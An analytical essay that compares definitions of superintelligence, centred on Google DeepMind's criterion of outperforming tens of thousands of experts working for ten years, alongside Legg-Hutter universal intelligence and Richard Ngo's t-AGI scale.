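# Defining superintelligence by what large groups of experts achieve over years

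## What a definition of superintelligence has to specify

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually means an AI system far above human level across nearly all domains of intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the stage below it, at which an AI system is about as capable as a single human across most cognitive tasks. Researchers and companies use both terms but don't agree on where either begins.

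*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. Its meaning still varies by author. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg, defines an AGI as a system that performs like the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, defines it as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The RAND definition probably sets the higher bar, since the median adult could not step into most skilled jobs.

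Some AI systems surpassed the best humans years ago, but only at one task each. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, but *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes it as not competent at anything else. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino-acid sequence more accurately than the most capable scientists, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). If surpassing humans at one task were enough, ordinary computers would have counted as superintelligent long ago because of their arithmetic. Genewein and colleagues therefore don't count either program as an ASI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such cases "domain-specific" superintelligence, a label that Erler and Müller (2025) apply to the chess computer Deep Blue in *AI as IA*.

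Bostrom also wrote the definition that most later authors start from. *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good had imagined a machine far better than "any man however clever" at every kind of intellectual work. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) required an intellect much smarter than "the best human brains in practically every field". Both earlier definitions use the cleverest individuals as the standard, whereas the 2014 definition refers only to "humans".

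Bostrom goes on to distinguish three forms, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, quote in full.

- *Speed superintelligence* does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example, reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is a simulated brain running at ten thousand times the biological rate, which could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. (Four hours at that rate come to about four and a half years of thinking without a break.)
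- *Collective superintelligence* joins many smaller intellects into a system that vastly outperforms any existing one across many general domains. In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch illustrates it with a team of Einsteins.
- *Quality superintelligence* thinks at least as fast as a person and far better in kind. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares it to the gap between humans and other animals.

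Bostrom expects that each form could eventually produce the others, so the differences matter less in the long run than at the start. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify. The objection is correct, but it barely weakens Bostrom's argument because, as Koch remarks, an argument about existential risk requires only that an AI can outthink people, by whatever means. The lack of a quantifiable definition becomes a problem when someone wants to decide whether a particular system is superintelligent.

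### The choices behind a criterion

A definition of superintelligence has to replace the vague word "humans" with a human baseline, which is the human performance used for comparison. The baseline specifies who the people are, how many there are, how long they work and what tools they have. The definition also needs a set of tasks, a margin over the baseline, a standard of reliability, and a position on speed and cost.

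Burnell and colleagues propose rating an AI system by the percentage of people it outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A wider sample is easier to outperform. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a sample of all ages and health conditions includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so AI may match it more easily than it matches healthy, educated adults. A sample of specialists is harder to outperform, at least in the specialists' own fields.

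The number of humans a superintelligence must outperform is harder to specify, because "humans" could mean one person, the best person in each field, or a large organisation. Bostrom's 1998 paper excludes companies and the scientific community from being superintelligences, on the grounds that they are not intellects and do badly at much that a single brain does well, such as holding a real-time conversation. This restricts what may count as a superintelligence but leaves open what a superintelligence must beat. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets a more demanding standard, with intellectual feats that no human "or even collection of humans" can perform.

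A definition of superintelligence based on what groups of experts achieve needs to specify both the number of experts and how long they work, because the same total of expert-years can describe very different groups. An expert-year is one expert working for one year, so a hundred engineers working for five years and 500 engineers working for one year both make 500 expert-years. Few managers would expect the same product from both groups.

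A definition of superintelligence has to specify which tools people and AI systems can use, and the date at which human ability is measured. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI to have the same instructions, response format and access to external tools. They would also test an AI system with any tools its developers have built in. They admit that a model then seems to gain intelligence when engineers improve the software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Genewein and colleagues observe that better technology and education make people more capable, so the threshold keeps moving unless the definition fixes a date.

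The choice of tasks is the easiest one to abuse. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that whoever picks the tasks can choose them to get the verdict they want, and that in many claims about AGI the claimant does the picking. This is easy with AI because its capabilities are jagged, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" prevents this in principle, but in practice someone still has to list the domains and decide what share of them a system must pass, known as coverage.

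*Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky's 2016 entry on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a useful scale for margin and reliability. Par-human performance is about as good as most people's. Weakly superhuman performance beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. Strongly superhuman performance beats all humans by a significant margin. Optimal performance, the highest grade, cannot be improved on. Yudkowsky needs this grade because some tasks have a ceiling. For example, no system can force a win at noughts and crosses against a person who plays correctly. Yudkowsky therefore defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman, or else at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. A definition also needs a separate figure for reliability, because present AI systems are partly random, and Burnell and colleagues warn that repeated runs of one task can give wildly different results.

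Finally, a definition has to specify speed and cost, which many definitions leave out. Burnell and colleagues note that a system that fixes a software bug in a minute is far more useful than one that takes six hours. But speed depends on hardware and networks as well as on thinking, so they measure it separately from the ten cognitive abilities in their framework.

### One operating system, several verdicts

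An operating system, the software that manages a computer's hardware and runs its other programs, is a good example because writing one usually takes a large team several years. To give a sense of the scale AI has reached, Genewein and colleagues cite the conversion of Bun, a 500,000-line codebase, from the programming language Zig to Rust in under two weeks. Writing an operating system from nothing would be harder, because a conversion starts from a program that already works.

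Suppose an AI system does it anyway. Each attempt takes thirty days and $20 million of computing, and seven in ten attempts succeed. A successful result is slightly better than what a hundred experienced engineers would write in five years with the tools of 2010, and clearly worse than what a thousand would write. The system passes the criterion in the second column below. The other columns change one setting at a time and keep the AI the same.

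| Choice | Criterion the system passes | Changed setting | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Experienced engineers | The best engineers in the world | Probably fails, since its lead was slight |
| How many | 100 | 1,000 | Fails |
| How long | Five years | Fifteen years | Fails, if the engineers keep improving their work |
| Tools | Those of 2010 | Those of 2026, including AI | Fails, if the engineers can run the same AI and improve on its output |
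| Tasks | One operating system | Virtually all intellectual work | Unknown |
| Margin | Any | Far better | Fails |
| Reliability | More often than not | 19 attempts in 20 | Fails |
| Speed and cost | No limit | A tenth of the engineers' time, for under a million dollars | Passes on time, fails on cost |

Most of these changes make the definition harder to meet, but it is just as easy to weaken it. If the comparison group is a hundred adults picked at random, most of them cannot program, and the system wins by too much for the comparison to be informative. The row for tasks differs from the rest because a system could meet every other requirement in the table and still be superhuman only at programming. Such a system would not be an ASI, just as AlphaGo is not one for being superhuman at Go.

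### What the definition is for

The right setting in the table depends on what the definition is used for. Aguilera Briones distinguishes several uses that people tend to confuse. The three that matter most for superintelligence are forecasting it, recognising its arrival, and triggering a rule.

Forecasters want a target tied to measurable trends, and small differences in how that target is defined can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same outcome, was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues, who report these figures, add that rephrasing the question within a single definition can shift the answers by another ten to fifteen years. They do not attribute all disagreement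 to wording, since people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines.

A definition of superintelligence needs a test of whether it has arrived that independent evaluators can apply and agree on, including a clear account of what would count as failing. Aguilera Briones illustrates the problem by comparing six positions on the claim that current generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Current AI met definitions based on task performance, but did not meet those based on levels of capability, psychological test profiles or skill at learning new tasks. Economic definitions gave no answer because there was too little evidence about labour substitution, and the sixth position does not allow yes-or-no verdicts. A single author chose and scored these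 definitions using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual scores are open to dispute and the systems have since changed. The split would probably survive a rescoring because the definitions measure different things.

A rule that triggers a protective measure has to take effect while protection is still possible. Some false alarms are acceptable in such a rule, though they would be ruinous in an official announcement that superintelligence had arrived. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers of this sort for revising plans that assume slow progress, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either trigger can be used without defining superintelligence.

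### The main positions

Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, varies both the size of the group and its working time, so a system can meet the standard for small groups and short periods before it meets the standard for large groups and long periods. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom (in 1998) measure AI against individuals, however able. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human performance as the anchor for benchmarks and proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* argues that there is no standard human level and proposes giving people and AI systems a separate rating for each of several abilities.

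## The DeepMind criterion: tens of thousands of experts for ten years

Genewein and colleagues define an ASI as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts in virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The top level of an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues is similar but uses individual experts instead of groups. To give the idea "a bit more flavor", Genewein and colleagues add that an ASI must, at a minimum, reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem, with the technology and "cultural artifacts" of 2010.

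The report has changed since June 2026. An earlier version already included the large group of experts, the ten years and the 2010 limit, but had no speed requirement. The 11 November version keeps these and adds that an ASI should do the same work in perhaps a tenth of the time, which makes the criterion harder to meet.

### The group

The DeepMind criterion uses a group about as large as an entire specialised research field or a big corporation. The paper doesn't argue for tens of thousands over, say, five thousand or half a million. It says ASI should be a clear step change above AGI, which it places at the level of the median person. A system that narrowly beat a team of ten would be hard to tell apart from a good AGI.

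Genewein and colleagues also set the bar as high as a large group of experts to avoid having to separate individual AIs from collectives. A company can run one model as millions of copies, which can share their memories and whatever they learn, and it is unclear whether this is one AI or millions. If an ASI had to beat only a single person, the answer could determine whether a system qualifies, because a million copies of a mediocre AI might together outproduce any human. Genewein and colleagues say explicitly that a single ASI may consist of millions of copies, and a million ordinary systems working together must meet the same standard as one brilliant system.

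A footnote makes the comparison stricter than it first appears. It measures a "collective" by the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the whole human population could achieve, whether through its best individual or through a team of the ideal size. Some work goes better with fewer people. A vote among thousands of strong chess players could easily produce worse moves than the world champion would choose alone, so the group can let the champion play alone. The same rule covers fields that have only a few hundred experts.

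The criterion includes the older standard of outperforming the best individual. A system that loses to the most gifted person in some field also loses to the group, since the group could have recruited that person. Outperforming a real organisation is not enough to meet the criterion, because the imagined group coordinates well, while a company with 20,000 engineers may lose much of their time to meetings, internal rivalry and duplicated work.

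### Ten years on one problem

The authors give no separate reason for choosing ten years or for restricting the group to a single problem. Ten years is long enough for a group to try several approaches, abandon the ones that fail and build on its own results. Working on a single problem makes the group far stronger than a corporation of the same size, which divides its staff among many products. An ASI has to beat what the corporation could do if all its staff worked on one problem for ten years.

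The stronger the human comparison group, the more tasks there are on which an AI can equal it but not beat it. If twenty thousand experts spent ten years translating a short letter, no person or AI could improve on the result. Yudkowsky's definition avoids this problem by accepting optimal performance as an alternative to superhuman performance. The DeepMind criterion has no such clause, so it makes sense only for problems hard enough to leave room for improvement after ten years of expert work.

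### The technology of 2010

The 2010 limit is meant to stop the threshold from rising as technology and education improve. Genewein and colleagues describe an extreme case in which people match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then letting it do the task. No AI could ever outperform humans who had that option. They consider this against the spirit of the definition and add that a group with the means of 2010 could not build an ASI.

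The authors do not say whether the group may invent new tools along the way. On a strict reading, the experts must use the technology of 2010 throughout. On a looser reading, they start with that technology and may improve it, but cannot reach ASI within ten years. The wording fits the looser reading slightly better, because it describes the group's effort as "insufficient" for building ASI, not as forbidden from doing so. The difference between the readings could be large in fields that rely on computing. The authors estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, which compounds to nearly 58-fold in ten years and about 650-fold between 2010 and 2026.

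The 2010 limit on technology also applies only to the humans. Biologists in 2010 did not have CRISPR gene editing, which researchers first demonstrated in 2012, while current AI systems have learned from many papers about it. An AI could therefore beat the group at some biological problems by recalling what others discovered after 2010. This advantage grows every year, even if AI systems get no better at making discoveries themselves.

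One remedy is to restrict the AI's knowledge as well. In a discussion of creativity, Genewein and colleagues quote a test of this kind from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asks whether an AI could devise general relativity from the information Einstein had in the early 1900s, but they don't build it into their criterion. Without such a restriction, the criterion measures what a system can deliver, including what it has learned from people, and is a weaker measure of how much the system could discover for itself.

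### Breadth, reliability and speed

The requirement to win in virtually all domains excludes narrow systems such as AlphaGo, because the authors want "superintelligence" to mean superhuman general intelligence. They expect progress to be jagged but don't state what share of domains a system may fail in and still count as superintelligent.

The criterion also doesn't put a number on "reliably". Few people would call a system reliable if it beat the group on only six problems out of ten. Elsewhere, the report describes an ASI more loosely, as regularly managing things that otherwise take a large organisation of experts. That description is easier to satisfy because a system could meet it by equalling the experts, while the criterion with numbers requires it to do better than them, even if only slightly.

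Speed matters because a system that needed ten years to beat a ten-year project would be of little practical use to anyone who needed the results sooner. The requirement is easiest to apply to work that consists mostly of thinking, such as mathematics or software, and much harder to apply to experimental science. Genewein and colleagues list real time among the fundamental limits on any ASI, because experiments on living organisms, economies or the weather can't be sped up unless someone can simulate those systems precisely enough. A medical trial that has to follow its patients for five years can't be finished in one, however intelligent the system running it. The word "perhaps" in the speed requirement is therefore important. A strict limit of a tenth of the time would rule out success in large parts of medicine and ecology, and a system that failed there could hardly be said to succeed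 in virtually all domains.

### The arithmetic

"Tens of thousands" of experts reasonably means at least 20,000 people. In ten years they would put in 200,000 expert-years, equal to 5,000 forty-year careers. The operating system in the earlier example took a hundred engineers five years, or 500 expert-years, so the group's effort would be enough for 400 such projects. An ASI has to surpass the result of this work in about one year.

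One way to reach that level is to run 20,000 copies of an AI, each as good as a human expert and ten times as fast. If the copies coordinated as well as the people, they would match the group's ten years of work in one year, and any further advantage would put them ahead. No single copy would need to be smarter than an expert. Running 200,000 copies at human speed for a year would provide the same total amount of labor but probably achieve less, because some steps cannot begin until others are finished.

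The report's own summary sets a much lower bar, describing an ASI as outperforming large groups of "thousands" of experts who work for "years". This does not strictly contradict the criterion, since tens of thousands are also thousands and ten years are also years, but a reader who sees only the summary will probably imagine something smaller. The table compares the lowest and highest ordinary readings of each wording.

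| Wording | Experts | Years | Expert-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, lowest reading | 2,000 | 2 | 4,000 |
| Summary, highest reading | 9,000 | 9 | 81,000 |
| Full criterion, lowest reading | 20,000 | 10 | 200,000 |
| Full criterion, highest reading | 90,000 | 10 | 900,000 |

The highest reading of the summary requires less than half as much work as the lowest reading of the full criterion, and the lowest reading of the summary requires only one-fiftieth as much. That lowest reading, four thousand expert-years, is the scale of one large engineering project. An AI could plausibly surpass it years before surpassing the concentrated work of a whole research field.

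The summary also omits the 2010 limit, which reopens the loophole of humans who build an ASI and then use it. The November version keeps the looser wording. Pethokoukis (2026), in *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, quotes only the summary's definition, so readers of the newsletter may never see the full criterion. Anyone who cites the DeepMind definition should therefore specify which wording they mean.

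### Why the authors accept a rough threshold

None of the numbers in the criterion follows from a theory. The authors accept this because they think of intelligence as a continuum. To make that idea precise, they use a mathematical measure that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had proposed almost twenty years earlier. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

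An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions and gives it rewards. One example is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a capable player will notice after a while and change the guess.

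The Legg-Hutter score adds up an agent's success in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is its score.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
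- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

The score is an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 6 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/64. An agent that earned 0.8 in the simple one and 0.1 in the complex one would score about 0.102. An agent that earned 0.4 and 0.9 would score only about 0.064, despite its higher total reward.

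Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The natural guess for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Agents that prefer simple explanations should do well on average, so the score rewards them.

The measure sensibly gives narrow systems low scores. Deep Blue plays chess superbly, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue gains almost nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter conclude that it would score below a very simple program that keeps a table of its past actions and repeats whichever has brought the most reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent, achieves the highest possible score, but nobody can build it because no computer can carry out the calculations it requires. Genewein and colleagues use AIXI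 as the upper end of a continuum on which AGI comes first and ASI much later.

They argue that nobody needs to specify the exact scores at which AGI and ASI begin on such a continuum, as long as an ASI scores significantly higher than an AGI. This is reasonable for their purpose, because their report is about the routes by which AI might progress from one to the other, and people can discuss those routes without agreeing on exact thresholds.

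### How much the score supports

However, nobody can use the score to locate either threshold. Legg and Hutter present it as a definition of intelligence rather than a practical test, since nobody can calculate $K$ exactly. They are also unsure whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, because human brains are specialised for processing sensory input. So nobody knows how far apart a median person and 20,000 experts would score.

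The preference for simple environments further weakens the connection with expert groups. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine almost the entire score. Large groups of experts are most useful on complicated problems, such as designing a drug or an aircraft, and an AI could get much better at these while hardly raising its score.

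A more technical objection is that the score depends on the programming language in which $K$ measures the shortest description. Formally, this is a choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching machines changes the complexity of a single environment by no more than a fixed number of bits, but it can change the overall score greatly. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI scores close to the minimum on some machines, and that for any computable strategy, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which that strategy scores close to the maximum.

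Leike and Hutter also show that the scale can have gaps. They imagine an environment in which the agent's first action decides whether it receives full reward forever or none at all. If this environment has 99.9 percent of the total weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. The argument for a rough threshold assumes that intelligence increases gradually, which is not true in this case.

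These examples depend on contrived machines, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind their main results unnatural. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, offer some evidence that an ordinary machine works better. They turned the score into a practical test by using random programs for a simple machine as environments. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small changes to the machine left the results qualitatively the same. This is encouraging, but they tried only one basic machine.

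Genewein and colleagues do not rely on the score literally. They note that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict the score to tasks of current or future human interest. They also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a model's architecture and training method, judged by average performance over a lifetime of learning. The expert-group criterion is instead about what a finished system can do. Two systems with the same score can have very different strengths, so a high score would not guarantee success in virtually all domains.

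The case for a rough threshold survives most of these objections because it assumes only that general ability comes in degrees. Any graded measure would support it equally well. But a threshold precise enough for discussing how AI might develop may still be too vague for deciding whether a particular system has crossed it. Applying the definition directly would lead to impractical benchmarks, as the paper acknowledges.

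### Two other thresholds in the same report

Genewein and colleagues leave a wide gap between AGI, at the level of the median person, and ASI, above the level of a research field, and they acknowledge that something important could happen in between. They think a system that performed at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no better, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. Nobody is an expert in law, surgery, structural engineering and Mandarin poetry at once, so such a system would exceed every individual in breadth without exceeding the best specialist in anything. They don't name this level because their report doesn't need finer distinctions. It may be the more relevant threshold for the effects of AI on work, since most employers hire individual experts and not entire research fields.

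The November version also considers, but does not adopt, a definition based on "human obsolescence", under which ASI arrives when adding humans to an AI system no longer improves the result. This definition doesn't require imagining a group of experts or fixing a date for the technology available to them. Evaluators could give the same problem to an AI alone and to the same AI with human help. If people with the latest tools still improve the result, the system is not yet ASI.

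This would measure something different from the main criterion. An AI might design a better vaccination campaign than 20,000 experts could, and still benefit from a local nurse who knows which clinics have a working refrigerator. It would pass the main criterion on that task but fail the alternative. An AI could also pass the alternative and fail the main criterion. People add nothing to a pocket calculator's multiplication, and they may add nothing to an AI that works too fast for them to follow, even if its results are mediocre. The outcome would also depend on how well the evaluators organised the cooperation, because a badly designed interface can prevent capable people from contributing.

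## Other definitions built on groups and time

The DeepMind criterion sets a single threshold of tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Three years earlier, Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) proposed a scale on which both the working time and the number of people can vary. Ngo thought a yes-or-no threshold for AGI would become less useful as AI approached it.

### From one second to one year

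On this scale, a system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. Ngo gives examples for six lengths of time.

| Time the experts have | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| One second | Recognising an object, answering a trivia question, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| One minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, looking up a fact, blurring part of a photo |
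| One hour | Sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient, giving a legal opinion, writing a short article |
| One day | Reviewing a scientific paper, negotiating a business deal, developing a new app |
| One month | Founding a startup, supervising a large project, writing a new operating system |
| One year | Basically everything |

Ngo confirms in the comments that the time limit in his definition applies only to the people, not to the AI. A 1-hour AGI may spend a minute or a week on a legal opinion, provided the result is better than most lawyers could write in an hour. He also ignores how much computing the AI uses, because he expects that a system able to do a task will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computers. The DeepMind criterion is stricter about time, since it also requires the AI to be faster than the people.

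Ngo chose experts as the comparison because most people have little practice at most tasks, so beating "most humans" at chess or programming means little. He doubts that the exact level of expertise matters much. The word "most" in "most cognitive tasks" matters more. One commenter asks how to place a system that matches an expert's second of work at some tasks and an expert's day at others. The definition gives such a system a single number, but two systems with the same number could fail at different things, and neither would have to succeed in virtually all domains.

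The scale is convenient for forecasting. In 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs. He guessed very roughly that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, so that AI able to stay on course for several days would arrive in six or seven years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, replied that growth would speed up once AI took over much of AI research. His table puts t at 2,000 seconds in 2026 and makes it unlimited from 2027. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task an AI completes half the time, and this time horizon has grown much faster than Ngo guessed. But METR's tasks are mostly software, while a t-AGI has to handle most cognitive work.

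### Why the scale stops at one year

Some projects take people far longer than a year, and Ngo gives the proof of Fermat's last theorem as an example. He argues that people can almost always split such projects into parts that don't require an overview of the whole, even though an overview often helps. A system that can do any year-long part could then complete the project part by part.

This is plausible for a bridge or an aircraft, because engineers know from experience how to divide the work. It is less plausible for a proof of Fermat's last theorem. Mathematicians had known the problem for almost 350 years when, in the 1980s, they found the connection with elliptic curves that led to the proof. Before that, nobody could have divided the work correctly. Finding the right division can be the hardest step of a project, and a system that is excellent at year-long parts may not be able to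 do it. Ngo's "almost always" allows for exceptions, but they probably include many of the problems that people most want a superintelligence to solve.

Another commenter objects that gaining expertise takes longer than a year, since nobody becomes a surgeon or learns higher mathematics from scratch in that time. An AI that could do every existing profession but couldn't learn a new one would still leave work for people, because new professions keep appearing. Ngo did not answer this in the thread. His scale contains a partial answer, since becoming proficient in a new field is one of his examples for one month. But the people in his comparison are already experts at the start, so their years of training don't count. The ten years in the DeepMind criterion are long enough for people to train in a new profession and then practise it.

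### Why long tasks might be hard for AI

A scale based on time is useful only if longer tasks are systematically harder for AI. Ngo thinks they are, because they require coherence, the ability to keep pursuing a plan sensibly over a long period. He gives several reasons.

- People still struggle with coherence, although he assumes that evolution selected strongly for it.
- The longer a language model works on something, the less its situation resembles anything in its training data.
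- Training on long tasks takes much more computing.
- Long tasks also take more real time, so developers can collect fewer examples. At human speed, a single attempt at a task that runs for thirty days takes as long as 43,200 attempts at a one-minute task.

He also mentions that current model designs may be bad at long tasks, but puts little weight on this because he expects researchers to fix it.

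The argument from evolution is the weakest. A commenter points out that our ancestors needed persistent habits and attachments, while the abstract projects of modern experts draw on abilities that people have used for only about 50,000 years. Evolution has had little time to improve those abilities, so human difficulty with long projects is little evidence of how hard they are for a machine. The arguments about training are better, but developers can run many attempts at once and faster than people work, except where a task has to wait for the outside world. Kokotajlo also disputes these arguments. He expects that developers can train mostly on short tasks and add a little training on long ones, because a model that is very good at half-hour tasks will generalise quickly to longer ones.

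### Two kinds of month-long work

The most detailed criticism in the comments comes from Steven Byrnes, who argues that the content of the work matters more than its length. Byrnes once helped design an unusual lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over it, he had developed a set of concepts specific to that device. If someone suggested a weaker laser, he could list the consequences in a second, but his answer depended on weeks of learning about something with no close equivalent on the internet. Similarly, the physicist Ed Witten can instantly answer some questions about string theory that were far beyond the AI of 2023.

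Ngo replies that a month of original work on lidar is a one-month task, so his scale already predicts that it takes a 1-month AGI. He thinks it would be unfair to test an AI on the questions that one expert has just spent a month studying. Byrnes then suggests asking Witten to pose a question that no AI could answer and to answer it himself. Ngo responds that an AI could also pose a question that no person could answer in one second. Byrnes considers the one-second limit cheating, and Ngo answers that limiting people's time is the point of the scale.

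In his replies, Ngo defended the definition but not its usefulness. Byrnes compared two jobs that would each take a person about a month. One is summarising a 10,000-page book, which he expected AI to manage soon, partly because it can read many sections in parallel. The other is original research on lidar, which he thought language models would never manage without breakthroughs in algorithms. If he is right, "1-month AGI" combines tasks that AI will master many years apart, so the label does little to help predict what a system can do.

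Ngo concedes part of this. He doesn't expect AI to master all one-month tasks at the same time, only closer together than people would otherwise expect. He also thinks Byrnes underrates how hard a good summary is, because an expert who spends a month on a novel explores a web of new concepts in it, and AI will take much longer to match that quality than to produce a passable summary. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, including one, cited by Genewein and colleagues, about the equations of fluid flow. These results are hard to reconcile with a barrier to original research that lasts "forever", at least in mathematics.

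### Adding more people

A plain t-AGI only has to beat individual experts. Ngo expects the first system that beats experts given 100 hours to be far better than anyone at one-hour tasks, so a longer t already implies some superhuman ability. To describe superhuman ability directly, he adds a number of people, n. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together on a task for time t. Even (1 year, 1)-AGI is a stricter standard than 1-year AGI, because the system must outperform the most gifted person in each field and not just most experts.

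Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outperform roughly the whole of humanity working together for a year. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly defines it as an AI that is better at every cognitive task than any human, "likely every human combined".

A commenter asks how anyone could measure this, given that eight billion people cannot work together on one task. Ngo did not answer this question either, and his definition depends heavily on the answer. If the eight billion organise themselves as people really do, they might spend most of the year deciding who is in charge, and an AI could beat them without being especially intelligent. If they coordinate perfectly, the group includes every living expert, with billions of assistants, and the standard is very high. The DeepMind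 criterion has a milder version of this problem. Its group is also imaginary, but real corporations with tens of thousands of employees give people some idea of what such a group can achieve.

### Corporations, organisations and a country of geniuses

Companies developing AI have used looser comparisons with groups. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described superintelligence as future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would be better than experts in most fields and carry out "as much productive activity as one of today's largest corporations".

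This is a forecast more than a definition, and it combines a measure of quality, exceeding expert skill, with a measure of quantity, productive activity, which a company can increase by running more copies of an ordinary system. It is also unclear how large the corporation should be, since Walmart employs about two million people but Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, employs only tens of thousands. Because a corporation's staff work on many separate jobs, an AI could match its output without solving any problem that is too hard for a small team.

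OpenAI has changed its comparison since then. In July 2024 it showed employees a scale of five levels, a spokesperson told Fortune (2024). Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations, the last being "AI that can do the work of an organization". OpenAI called these levels of AGI and did not call the fifth superintelligence. It also dropped the word "largest", so the fifth level could refer to an organization of any size. Later that month, according to 311 Institute, OpenAI described the levels as a work in progress.

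More recent accounts of OpenAI's usage don't mention groups. Time reports that Altman sees scientific discovery as a key difference between AGI and superintelligence. In an April article about OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, Fortune (2026) described superintelligence as the point at which AI can outperform the smartest humans, which is close to the individual standard that Bostrom used in 1998.

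Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" instead of "AGI" or "superintelligence". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can do anything a remote worker can. It can work on its own for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and other machines through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

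Amodei's definition describes what the AI consists of, whereas the DeepMind criterion specifies a result that the AI has to achieve. Two million copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed would do 20 to 200 million years of human work in a year, which is 100 to 1,000 times the total effort of the DeepMind group. But Amodei requires each copy to work independently only for weeks, which makes it roughly a 1-month AGI on Ngo's scale, apart from its greater skill. A country of geniuses would supply enough labour to beat the DeepMind group, but it could manage a ten-year project only if the copies could split that project into parts lasting weeks.

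Amodei repeats the 2024 definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) and illustrates it with a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. Such a country would do 500 million person-years of work a year. Amodei uses the illustration to explain what a national security adviser should worry about, so the 50 million is probably not a new threshold.

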